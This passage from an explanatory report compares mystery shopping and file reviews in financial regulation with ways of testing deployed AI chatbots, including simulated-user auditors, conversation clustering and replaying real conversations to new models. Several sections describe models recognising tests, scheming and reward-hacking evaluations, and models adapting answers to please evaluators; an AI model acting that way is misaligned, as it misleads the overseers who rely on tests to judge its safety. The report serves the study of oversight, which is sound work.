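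Shoppers can therefore discover harms, but only in situations that somebody thought to create. The American researchers chose the portfolios in advance and the Indian researchers chose the mistaken beliefs, but neither group could know how advisers would react. A regulator looking for harms it did not anticipate can vary its profiles at random, include some that test no particular suspicion, and ask someone to listen to the recordings without a checklist. Such listening can find cases like the adviser who entered a 20-year term. The FSA says that manipulation of this kind did not lead to poor outcomes in the shops it assessed, so scoring them for suitability alone would have missed it.

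Recordings also let another assessor rescore the same visits by a different standard when people disagree about what counts as suitable advice. Anagol and colleagues describe a European Commission exercise with 1,200 visits in 27 countries, in which assessors rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. The assessors had treated recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, whereas standard financial theory favours a diversified portfolio that includes shares.

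### Cost, ethics and harms after the sale

Shopping is labour-intensive. Each shopper could do at most two shops, so the FSA's review needed at least 116 shoppers, and somebody then had to assess every recording. Mazer and colleagues typically used 100 to 150 visits per product, which was enough to detect differences in how staff treated different kinds of customer but is too few to detect rare harms reliably. If a fault affects one customer in 100, there is about a 10% chance that 231 visits will miss it, and about a 68% chance that 38 visits to a single firm will.

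Shoppers also deceive staff who have not agreed to take part, and take up their time. The FCA expects its exercises to follow the Market Research Society's code of practice. Shoppers need protection too. In the bank advice review, they discussed their real finances without knowing that a regulator was involved and would receive the recordings, so shoppers' consent in such exercises should cover this. A firm may be tempted to punish an employee after one bad visit, but that is harder to justify than using many visits to judge the firm.

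An adviser who suspects a shopper will probably follow the rules more carefully, which makes the firm look better than it is. Shoppers who use their own circumstances are harder to spot than actors with a script. In Kenya, the World Food Programme asked people who received its aid to make real transactions with their own debit cards. In one scheme, the agents who paid out cash typed in the customer's PIN in 73% of 73 visits, although most of these customers had memorised it. In another, the receipt did not match the amount taken from the card in 8 of the 29 cases with an itemised shop receipt, which a shopper who left before paying would have missed.

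For the same reason, mystery shoppers miss anything that goes wrong after a sale. Some Santander customers paid for a service that included regular reviews of their investments. Consultants who checked a sample of files found that the bank had not booked the reviews in more than half of them. The regulator's shoppers never bought anything, so they could not have discovered this. They would also have missed an insurer rejecting a claim years later, as happened with payment protection insurance.

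Shoppers who are already customers can test some of this later service. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice* (Stevens, 2026) describes how the charity Money and Mental Health tested a bank's in-app chat. Its shopper said that a mental health problem was affecting their spending, and the chatbot passed them to a member of staff within about a minute. When the shopper said they were uncomfortable using the telephone, the adviser transferred them to a specialist team in the same chat. The charity had worked with the bank for years, and one good conversation cannot show how the bank usually treats such customers. But the same approach, with enough shoppers, could test how easily customers can withdraw money, cancel a policy or make a complaint.

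## Posing as users to test deployed AI systems

Anyone can test a chatbot by opening an account and asking it questions. Regulators, broadcasters and campaign groups have all done this while posing as ordinary users. The method is similar to mystery shopping at a bank, but the tester doesn't need an appointment or £30,000 to invest, and gets a complete transcript every time. Chatbots also differ from bank advisers in ways that affect how far anyone can trust the results.

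### Invented voters in the Netherlands

Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested whether chatbots could match voters to parties. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check* that the AP gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the chatbots had to name the three parties that fitted best. Al Jazeera puts the total at 1,500 profiles, but 200 for each of the 15 parties then in parliament would be 3,000.

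The AP built each profile around one party, so it knew the right answer in advance and nobody had to judge afterwards what counted as good political advice. It also compared the chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that ask voters roughly 30 questions and compare their answers with the parties' positions.

The chatbots' first choice was the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would have named one of these two in about 13% of cases. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party first, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

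The AP was looking for unreliable advice and found it, but its profiles covered every party, so it could detect a lean towards any of them without guessing which in advance. Nobody seems to have predicted that the chatbots would often recommend JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage. The AP's project manager suggested that a chatbot picks the party that looks like a safe choice at the voter's end of the spectrum. That might explain why the chatbots recommended the two big parties but hardly why they recommended JA21, and he acknowledged that outsiders cannot work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer.

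The AP ran the test again for the municipal elections of March 2026. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the software company Beeble, reports that the chatbots often ignored local parties, a fault that a test about national parties could not have revealed. Researchers in Denmark also found that chatbots favoured certain parties when asked for voting advice (University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026)).

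Local journalists had meanwhile found a worse fault in AI voting aids, which in some municipalities had shown voters parties that did not exist, according to the Dutch interior ministry's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). Most of the coverage concerned keus.nl, a website built on Anthropic's Claude. Its creator took the site offline. The AP's 2025 test would have scored an invented party as a wrong answer, but it covered only four general chatbots. A regulator that tests only the best-known products will miss faults in the small services that other people build on the same models.

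### Companion apps and news questions

The AP had tested nine popular companion and therapy apps earlier in 2025. DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be “addictive and damaging”* (2025) reports that the apps gave inappropriate and sometimes dangerous replies when testers raised mental health problems, and rarely told users in crisis to seek professional help. A regulator could have predicted these failures. The AP also found that the apps, which rely on models trained mainly on English, gave worse answers in Dutch. A developer that ran all its safety tests in English would have missed this familiar risk in an unexpected place.

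The largest of these exercises was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, repeated a BBC study with 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages. The BBC had reported in February 2025 that AI assistants made many mistakes when answering questions about current affairs. For the larger study, the participants put common news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, the German broadcaster, gives "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" as an example. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers.

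According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, journalists found at least one problem, however minor, in 81% of answers and sourcing problems in 31%, such as crediting a broadcaster with a claim it never made. The rate of sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

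This study mostly confirmed a suspicion, since it set out to find whether the problems the BBC had seen were isolated or widespread. Repeating the earlier method also showed that, on questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. The assistants had probably improved, although news questions date quickly and the second set may have been easier.

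Because journalists read whole answers, they could also notice faults other than factual errors. The EBU's toolkit, published with the study, lists refusals to answer legitimate questions, an overconfident tone, and answers, including sycophantic ones, that change with the wording of the question. The broadcasters have a stake in the results because the assistants use their reporting and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce the law against AI companies. Someone without a stake could rescore a sample of the answers, as with recordings of mystery shops. The EBU hopes to continue the research on a rolling basis.

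### What is easier than in a bank

The main advantage of testing AI systems this way is volume. The FSA's review of bank advice rested on 231 visits. With 1,500 profiles and four chatbots, the AP would have had 6,000 replies. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, the chance of missing it is about 79% with 231 conversations and less than 1% with 6,000. This assumes that the invented users resemble the real users who encounter the fault.

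Testers can also run experiments that would be awkward in a branch, such as sending the same request a hundred times and changing only the user's age, language or stated opinion to see whether the answers differ. These tests don't deceive employees or take up their working time. The transcripts are complete, so someone can search them for a new kind of fault months later.

Reading the answers is still expensive. The broadcasters had journalists do it, which limited them to thousands of answers rather than hundreds of thousands. The AP avoided this cost because the answers it needed were party names, which a computer can check, but few questions have such simple answers.

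### What is harder

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to a particular message, a tester who sends the message once will usually see nothing wrong. A tester who sends it 20 times still has a 36% chance of missing the fault, and it takes about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Testers also need a wide range of questions, because asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers but reveals little about how the chatbot responds to anything else people ask.

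Memory and personalisation make AI systems respond differently to testers than to long-standing users. Many of the delusion cases developed over weeks of conversation, and Adam Raine had used ChatGPT for months. A tester with a new account and a single question would not have seen what those users saw. To get closer to their experience, testers have to keep the same persona for weeks with memory switched on, which makes each test slow and costly again.

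The product can also change during the test. OpenAI's June 2026 study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than from that model to the next, though the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions while it is in use, which may explain part of the variation. A result from March may therefore not describe what users get in May, even if the product has the same name. Testers should date every conversation and repeat a fixed core of questions every few weeks.

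Testers also have less secure access to chatbots than the FCA has to financial firms. The FCA's rulebook provides for mystery shopping, and firms expect it. Chatbot providers commonly forbid automated use of their apps and false details at sign-up, so a campaign group that poses as a 13-year-old may break the terms of service and lose its accounts. The group can send its questions through the API, the connection that providers offer to programmers, but the replies may then be generated without the app's standing instructions, memory and filters. A regulator would do better to obtain explicit legal authority to test the consumer product.

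### Letting an AI play the user

In a fixed script, the next question is the same whatever the chatbot says. A person who gets an unhelpful reply may explain more, get annoyed, or say that the clinic is closed until Monday and ask what to take in the meantime. To imitate this on a large scale, developers use a second language model to play the user.

Anthropic's Petri is an open-source tool of this kind. It works in three stages:

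1. A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as a user who slowly reveals that he wants to deceive his employer.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation. It writes the user's messages, makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and decides what to try next after reading each reply.
3. An AI judge scores the finished conversations, and the researcher reads those that look worst.

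The auditor can follow up on an odd reply, and so reach faults that appear only at the tenth message or after a particular excuse. Researchers still choose the situations, as they did in the audit studies of financial advisers, and the auditor can try only the approaches it generates. Each model also faces a different conversation, which makes scores harder to compare. It makes sense to use simulated users to find a fault, then turn the conversation that exposed it into a fixed script and run that many times to measure how often the fault occurs.

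Petri looks mainly for serious misconduct, such as deception, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, checked Petri's results against more ordinary conversations. They took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had 15 models from four companies answer them. An AI judge then looked for anything it considered misaligned, without being given a list of faults. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on which model was worse in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

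This is surprising, because WildChat consists largely of very short conversations, and about 3% of the sample were single-message greetings. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. Models that behave badly in everyday chats may also be more likely to behave badly when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary failings, such as making things up or refusing too little, and reflect serious misconduct less than its scenarios suggest. Either way, a supervisor looking for unknown harms will learn more from reading Petri's transcripts than from its overall ranking.

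The judge in this comparison was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. The researchers tried a different judge and the ranking barely changed, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort AI tests just as an adviser's suspicion distorts mystery shopping.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was evaluating its behaviour and, separately, for reasoning about how it was being assessed, which they call metagaming.

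| Conversations | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an evaluation of its behaviour | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed to the model | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Coding test (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics test (AIME) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

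Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The detector correctly flagged between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests in each of the study's six groups. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it wrongly flagged as tests came from students with homework and people trying out the model for fun.

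The first column overstates the problem in one respect. It shows that the model can identify a test when it is given the whole transcript and asked to, but the model may not have considered whether it was being tested while it was answering. In the mathematics test, for example, the detector identified almost every transcript as a test, but the model had seldom reasoned about how it was being assessed.

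Recognition is also less reliable when tests are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is a test, and a model flags tests and real conversations at the rates in the table, it would flag about 540 real conversations for every test. If it behaved better whenever it flagged a conversation, most of those who benefited would be real users. Testers who use the ordinary app can hide among these users if their messages look similar. A bare list of 30 political opinions followed by a request for the best party might reveal the test.

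OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports more broadly in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening in its tests of models before release. Any count of how often a model suspects a test should be compared with how often it suspects one in real use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would not be telling the two apart.

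### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the test makes it look safer than it is. The test could also make it look less safe than it is, since a model that thinks no real person is involved may take less care. Suspicion doesn't affect the result if the model would give the same answer either way.

Williams and colleagues found that the model's thoughts about being tested were judged to affect its decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations. This suggests that recognising a test sometimes changes the model's behaviour. But this evidence relies on interpreting the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced its decisions. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI now warns that a model which notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect.

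The models ranked in nearly the same order on Petri's artificial scenarios as on WildChat's prompts, which came from real people. If recognising a test had greatly improved the behaviour of some models and not others in Petri, the two rankings should have differed more. However, the comparison would not reveal a distortion that made every model look safer by a similar amount. A regulator could therefore put more trust in a finding that one chatbot is worse than another than in a finding that either is safe.

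Testers can check whether a model answers differently when it treats a message as a test. They can write a message that reads like real use, with a reason for asking and the usual spelling mistakes, and send copies of it, half with an added sentence saying that this is a test. A consistent difference shows that the model does answer differently for that kind of request. Finding no difference is only mildly reassuring, because a model may respond differently to clues it detects than to an explicit statement.

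Testers can also make tests harder for an AI system to recognise. They can run a detector over a few hundred planned conversations to find the ones that look artificial, then compare the results with those for real conversations to see how much work remains. If a chatbot uses tools, the invented files and search results must be consistent with one another, because contradictions can reveal the test. Copying how people really write also helps. AISI did this for RealityTest, released in June 2026, which checks in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI, using questions based on how real users ask.

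Even testers who pose convincingly as users will miss harms that arise only from requests they didn't think to make. The AP learned about invented parties from local news, not from the fictional voters it used for testing. Finding such harms requires looking at conversations that real users started.

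## Outcome testing: re-judging a sample of customer files

In outcome testing, reviewers reassess a sample of real customers' cases to judge whether the firm served each customer well, whereas mystery shoppers see only the sales they set up themselves. Reviewers can find bad advice that the customer never noticed, and a properly drawn sample also shows how common it is.

The procedure has seven steps:

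1. Define the population, for example everyone whom advisers told to move a pension between two dates. This requires a complete list, because nobody can sample customers who are missing from it.
2. Draw the sample, either at random or with extra files from places where trouble seems likely.
3. Have trained reviewers judge each case by the rules and facts that applied at the time, ignoring the firm's own verdict.
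4. Have a second reviewer mark some of the files without seeing the first result. If the two often disagree, the findings depend heavily on who did the marking.
5. Record "cannot tell" as a separate result.
6. Estimate the rate of bad cases in the whole population, with a margin of error.
7. Trace the causes, and look for other customers whom the same causes affected.

### The British Steel pension transfers

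The British Steel Pension Scheme had about 130,000 members and promised them an income for life. Their employer, Tata Steel, was in financial difficulty and separated from the scheme in 2017. From October to December that year, members had to choose between a new scheme with smaller annual increases and the Pension Protection Fund, a lifeboat fund that usually pays somewhat less than the original pension.

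About 44,000 members who had not yet started drawing their pensions could instead give up the guaranteed income and move its cash value, £365,000 on average, into a personal pension whose value depended on investments. Anyone whose pension was worth more than £30,000 first had to consult an adviser authorised by the FCA. The National Audit Office (NAO) counted 7,834 members who transferred (*Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme*, 2022).

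The FCA told advisers in its guidance to start by assuming that a transfer would be unsuitable. But most advisers were paid only if the member transferred, and 79% of the members they advised did. One steelworker, whom the NAO calls John, met his adviser twice, for 20 minutes each time. The adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money, but by 2020 it had lost £80,000.

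Complaints were a poor guide to the problem. In a 2017 survey, 91% of the 288 members who answered the question believed their adviser had acted in their best interests. By early 2022, only a quarter of those advised to transfer had taken a complaint to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme. Some did not complain because they felt loyal to a local adviser, and others because they blamed themselves.

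The FCA's file reviews gave a very different picture:

| Reviewers' verdict | British Steel transfers (192 files) | Other pension transfers (377 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 47% | 17% |
| Cannot tell | 32% | 28% |
| Suitable | 21% | 55% |

The NAO treats the second column as the market in general, but according to the FCA's *Consumer redress scheme for unsuitable advice* (2022), the 17% came from higher-risk firms. The gap between British Steel and ordinary transfers may therefore have been even wider. A later sample of 392 British Steel files from 101 firms put the unsuitable share at 46% (95% confidence interval 39% to 52%).

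### The time lost before the reviews

The FCA was already testing advice on pension transfers two years before the steelworkers had to choose. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against the FCA, reports that the first review ran from October 2015 to March 2016. The FCA looked at the first 35 firms on a list, contacted 22, asked six for data and read 29 files from four. The Commissioner could not establish how the FCA had ordered the list. A second review, of 71 files, began nine months after the first ended.

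The NAO gives results for 88 of these early recommendations, from 13 firms. Reviewers found 17% unsuitable, compared with about 4% in other kinds of financial advice, and could not judge another 36%. If the 88 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the unsuitable share would run from about 11% to 26%, well above 4%. But the FCA had picked firms it considered risky, so it could not tell how common bad advice was across the market. It told the Complaints Commissioner that it could not get the resources for larger reviews because nothing indicated a systemic failing, though reviews this small were unlikely to indicate one.

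The FCA says it first had "actionable intelligence" about British Steel on 7 and 8 November 2017. It estimates that 58% of the transfers followed advice given between October and December 2017, so a six-month review would have finished too late for most of the members who transferred.

The FCA could have detected the problem in time with a small, quick sample. Suppose it had read 20 random British Steel files that October and decided to act if four or more contained unsuitable advice. If the true rate of unsuitable advice had been 4%, as in other kinds of advice, the chance of a false alarm would have been under 1%. At a rate of 47%, the chance of missing the problem would also have been under 1%.

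The FCA could not have drawn such a sample at the time because it did not know which firms were advising the steelworkers. The transfer requests were held by the scheme's trustees, whom the FCA does not regulate. The Complaints Commissioner points out that the FCA could have written to every firm with permission to give this advice.

Earlier action would probably have helped. In November 2017 the FCA began holding seminars for advisers, and by March 2018 ten high-risk firms had agreed to stop advising on transfers. Reviewers later judged 25% of the advice from January to March 2018 unsuitable, down from 53% in the previous three months. Some of this fall may have had other causes, such as a change in which members sought advice.

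The FCA began its larger file review in June 2018, but firms did not start reassessing their advice under a compulsory redress scheme until February 2023. The Commissioner called the file reviews "incremental, slow and backward-looking" and upheld the complaint that the FCA had acted too late. The FCA disagrees with that finding and argues that the circumstances were unique, though it says it has learned important lessons.

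### What the marking form can and cannot find

Reviewers need a common standard, or two of them may reach different verdicts on the same file. The FCA's *Defined Benefit Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)* is a form that provides one. The FCA used it in its 2019 review and published it in 2021. The FCA's *Training on the Defined Benefits Advice Assessment Tool (DBAAT)* teaches reviewers the form over two days. They first check whether the adviser collected enough information about the client, then judge the advice to transfer and the choice of new investments. Later parts cover what the adviser disclosed and whether the advice caused the client to transfer.

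The form lists examples of unsuitable advice. If a reviewer ticks even one, the form suggests the rating "potentially unsuitable", but the reviewer makes the final decision and records the reasons. The British Steel version also guards against hindsight. For example, reviewers compare a transfer advised in June 2017 with the Pension Protection Fund, because advisers did not yet know enough about the new scheme.

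When the FCA consulted on using this version for redress, 63% of those who answered the question thought it was the wrong tool for judging suitability. They complained that it gave examples of bad advice but none of good, and that its yes-or-no questions left out "soft facts" such as a client's wish to retire early. Most respondents were firms, many of which might have to pay compensation. The FCA replied that reviewers could take soft facts into account and overrule the suggested rating.

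The bigger difficulty in finding unanticipated harms is that reviewers mostly find the problems their form covers. The FCA said its reviewers had judged the choice of new investments in only 257 of the first 365 files, and found it unsuitable in 44. They skipped this part in the other 108, so any bad investment advice in those files went uncounted. Sometimes this was because information was missing or another firm had chosen the investments, and sometimes because the transfer itself was the main concern.

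Patterns across customers are also hard to see when each form covers only one customer. Some British Steel advisers had used standardised advice to save time, and a single copy of a standard paragraph can look like personal advice. In eight of the files, all from one firm, an unauthorised third party had introduced the client. To find patterns like these, someone has to compare the files and read the reviewers' free-text notes together. The form can help by including a space for reviewers to describe anything that surprised them, whether or not it affected the rating.

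Incomplete files deserve the same attention. Reviewers could not judge 28% to 36% of the files in the early reviews, the British Steel sample and the comparison group because they lacked information. Those gaps were themselves a finding, since advisers had recommended giving up a guaranteed income without recording enough to justify it.

The unclear files should not be split in the same proportions as the others, because they probably contain a smaller share of unsuitable advice. According to the FCA's *Transcript for DBAAT video*, a reviewer can still assess the advice in an incomplete file if there is enough evidence, but should do so only when the advice looks unsuitable. Reviewers therefore tend to rate an incomplete file "unsuitable" if the advice looks bad and leave it as "cannot tell" if the advice looks acceptable. In the sample of 192, the true share of unsuitable advice could be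 from 47% to 79%, but is probably nearer 47%.

Reviewers can resolve many unclear cases by asking the customer. The FCA did not normally do this in its own reviews, but it required firms to do so in the redress scheme, where only 1.6% of cases could not be judged. Asking also helps when a file looks complete but is false. John's adviser is unlikely to have written down the rugby tickets, and the bank advisers who recorded the wrong investment period for mystery shoppers left files that looked sound.

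Second checks can introduce a bias of their own. Where its own staff marked British Steel files, the FCA had a second person check every "unsuitable" rating but only 20% of the rest. Suppose 40 files in 100 contain unsuitable advice, and the first reviewers misjudge one in ten of both the good and the bad files. They will rate 36 bad files and six good ones as unsuitable. The second check clears the six good files but finds only about one of the four bad files the first reviewers missed, so the final count is 37 instead of 40. This protects firms from false accusations but underestimates the harm. To estimate the rate fairly, a regulator can double-mark a random sample of all the files.

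### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read *n* random files and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all cases is bad, the chance that every file in the sample is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

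| Random files read, all clean | Rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 60 | Above about 5% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* if the sample contains one bad file and to about 6.3/*n* if it contains two. The same arithmetic applies to a random sample of conversations with an AI system.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every bad case. If they miss half, 300 clean files rule out only rates above 2%. Reviewers may miss nearly all cases of a harm that nobody has thought of, and a clean sample would then prove very little. A file that nobody can judge does not count as clean.

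The limit also applies only to the population as a whole. If one customer in 20 speaks little English, a sample of 300 will include about 15 such customers, and 15 clean files cannot rule out a rate of 18% among them.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

Random samples contain few bad cases when harm is uncommon, so reviewers spend most of their time on good ones. In a risk-weighted sample, they take more files from where they expect problems.

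A hypothetical firm has 10,000 customers. Of the 1,000 who bought a complicated product, 10% got bad advice, as did 1% of the other 9,000. That makes 190 bad cases, or 1.9% of customers. A random sample of 200 files would contain about four of them. A sample of 150 files from the complicated product and 50 from the rest would contain about 15, giving reviewers many more cases from which to trace causes.

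But about 8% of the files in the second sample are bad, four times the true rate. To correct for this, analysts weight each file by the number of customers it represents. Each file from the complicated product represents about seven customers, and each of the 50 ordinary files represents 180. The estimated total is about 100 bad cases if all the ordinary files are clean, but about 280 if one is bad. With this sample, the firm learns more about the complicated product but less about its other customers.

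The British Steel sample needed similar corrections. The FCA had 309 files from 36 firms it considered higher-risk and 83 from 70 other firms, and it had oversampled firms that had handled few transfers. The advice was unsuitable in 39% of the files in each group. After weighting, the figure was 41% for the higher-risk firms and 51% for the others. Without weighting, the firms with few transfers, which seem to have given better advice, would have counted for too much. Some firms nevertheless called the weighting a failed attempt to reduce bias.

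The difference between 41% and 51% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the firms on the higher-risk list gave worse advice. More than half of the estimated 3,057 unsuitable transfers came from firms that were not on the list, and a regulator that read only the listed firms' files would have missed them. Unanticipated harms are especially easy to miss this way because nobody knows where to expect them, so it makes sense to choose part of every sample at random.

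Selecting files by hand can also make a firm look better than it is. Of the 309 files from higher-risk firms, 97 were not chosen at random, and these were more often suitable than the rest. Without them, the unsuitable share at those firms for the main period would have been 45% instead of 39%.

Small groups remain a problem with either method. For firms with fewer than ten transfers, the FCA had 33 files and estimated that 19% of transfers were unsuitable, but the confidence interval ran from 6% to 50%. It decided not to review more files because of the cost and delay, and still included these firms in the redress scheme.

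### When firms mark their own files

A firm can test its own cases more often than a regulator and can easily phone its customers. But its reviewers work for the company that must pay if they find bad advice, and they may share its assumptions about what good advice looks like. A regulator is more independent and can compare firms, but it sees few files from each. In the British Steel sample, it read only one file from most firms outside the higher-risk list.

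The redress scheme required firms to judge their old advice again using the FCA's form, which allowed a rare comparison between their judgments and the FCA's. Firms rated 49% of the advice unsuitable, according to the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024). The FCA had estimated 45% for firms that were still authorised.

Firms can evidently judge their own files strictly under the right conditions. Here a senior manager had to vouch for the reviews, and firms had to report to the FCA every case they rated suitable. The FCA then reminded those customers that the ombudsman could look at their case again. But the two figures cover somewhat different cases, since the scheme left out customers who had already accepted compensation. The ombudsman upheld 55% of the 344 scheme complaints it resolved, so firms still made a fair number of mistakes.

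Both reviews judged the advice rather than the customer's eventual loss, which can change long after the sale. In about 70% of the scheme's unsuitable cases, the customer was owed nothing. The cost of buying a guaranteed income had fallen, so many personal pensions were now large enough to replace what their owners had given up. A review based only on losses would have judged the same advice differently in 2022 and 2024.

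Firms often summarise their own testing as a pass rate, which can mislead even when every file has been marked correctly. The pass rate for the 192 British Steel files would be 21% if only suitable files pass, 31% if the firm leaves out the unclear ones, and 53% if every file not proved unsuitable passes. A firm can report an even higher figure if it lets advisers add missing documents before it counts the results.

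A pass rate can also give every failure the same weight, whether it is a missing signature or a lost pension. At a firm with 10,000 customers, a 95% pass rate could mean that 500 people received bad advice. A board would learn more from a report that states how the firm chose the files, counts the unclear ones separately and describes the worst cases in full.

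## Sampling and judging real AI conversations

A developer that stores its users' conversations can review them much as the FCA reviewed pension files, by drawing a sample and judging each case afresh. The FCA's first British Steel sample had 192 files, while an AI judge can review hundreds of thousands of conversations.

### What changes when the file is a conversation

A stored conversation is a complete record of the exchange, unlike a pension file, but it doesn't show what happened after the user closed the app. A pension reviewer can phone the customer or look up what the pension is now worth, but a judge reading a conversation about a rash will not learn whether the user saw a doctor.

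Conversations are also cheaper to judge again than pension files, which people have to reopen one by one.

In a large sample, the judge's mistakes can cause far more error than chance does. In 700,000 conversations, a fault that affects 35 in 100,000 will turn up about 245 times, and chance will rarely change that number by more than about 13%. But suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. It will report 19 cases per 100,000 replies, and ten of them will be false. If the fault becomes twice as common, the count will rise only to 28.

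People can rule out false alarms by reading the flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find, because in this example the one missed fault is somewhere among 99,981 unflagged replies. A developer can instead add conversations with known faults and count how many the judge catches, although this is weak evidence of how well it catches faults that nobody has described yet.

### Clio: grouping conversations without a list

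Anthropic, the developer of Claude, created an early method of searching conversations without a list of faults to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which lets analysts look for "unknown unknowns" without reading anyone's conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and a short description. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still includes private information. Analysts then browse the groups on a map.

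Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, even though a single request of this kind looks like ordinary marketing.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test shows that it sorts familiar topics well, which is easier than finding a harm nobody has thought of. The system is cheap to run, at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. The published results left out business customers and everyone who used Claude through the API.

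The privacy rules make rare harms harder to find. If a group needs at least 50 conversations, a problem that appears in 10 of 100,000 will not get a group of its own. The developer can analyse a million conversations instead, but will still miss a problem that affects only a few people. Grouping by task also puts good and bad answers to the same request in the same group, so an analyst who wants to find bad advice has to ask the model to summarise something other than the task, such as how the conversation went wrong.

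Later work has focused on privacy and access. *Urania* (2025) offers an alternative with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost the same with or without any one conversation. Anthropic now calls its system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot in which outside researchers studied how people use Claude. Outside testers it asked to check the system's privacy could not identify any users. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz found in *CLIOPATRA* (2026) that private details can leak from systems of this kind, and they doubt that the check rules this out.

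### Replaying conversations to a new model

Reviewing stored conversations finds harm only after users have met it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which moves the review to before a model's release. It is a little like giving an adviser's old client notes to his replacement and seeing what she would recommend. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw recent user messages at random. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
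2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on the list.
4. Add any new kind to the list. Then fix the instructions that the AI judge will follow for each kind, so that nobody can change the standard later.
5. Count how often the judge finds each kind. That rate is the forecast for the released model.
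6. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecasts. Repeat the audit too, in case the list missed something important.

The last step is unusual in safety testing. A score of 98% on a set of difficult prompts makes no prediction that users could later prove wrong, but if a developer forecasts 20 cases per 100,000 replies and is wrong, everyone can see by how much.

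Old conversations also make convincing tests when replayed. In the earlier comparison of tests and real use, GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real conversations as tests at about the same rate.

The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But if a new model tended to lead users into a delusion over several weeks, the replay would show how it continues such a conversation but not how often it starts one.

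### How accurate the forecasts were

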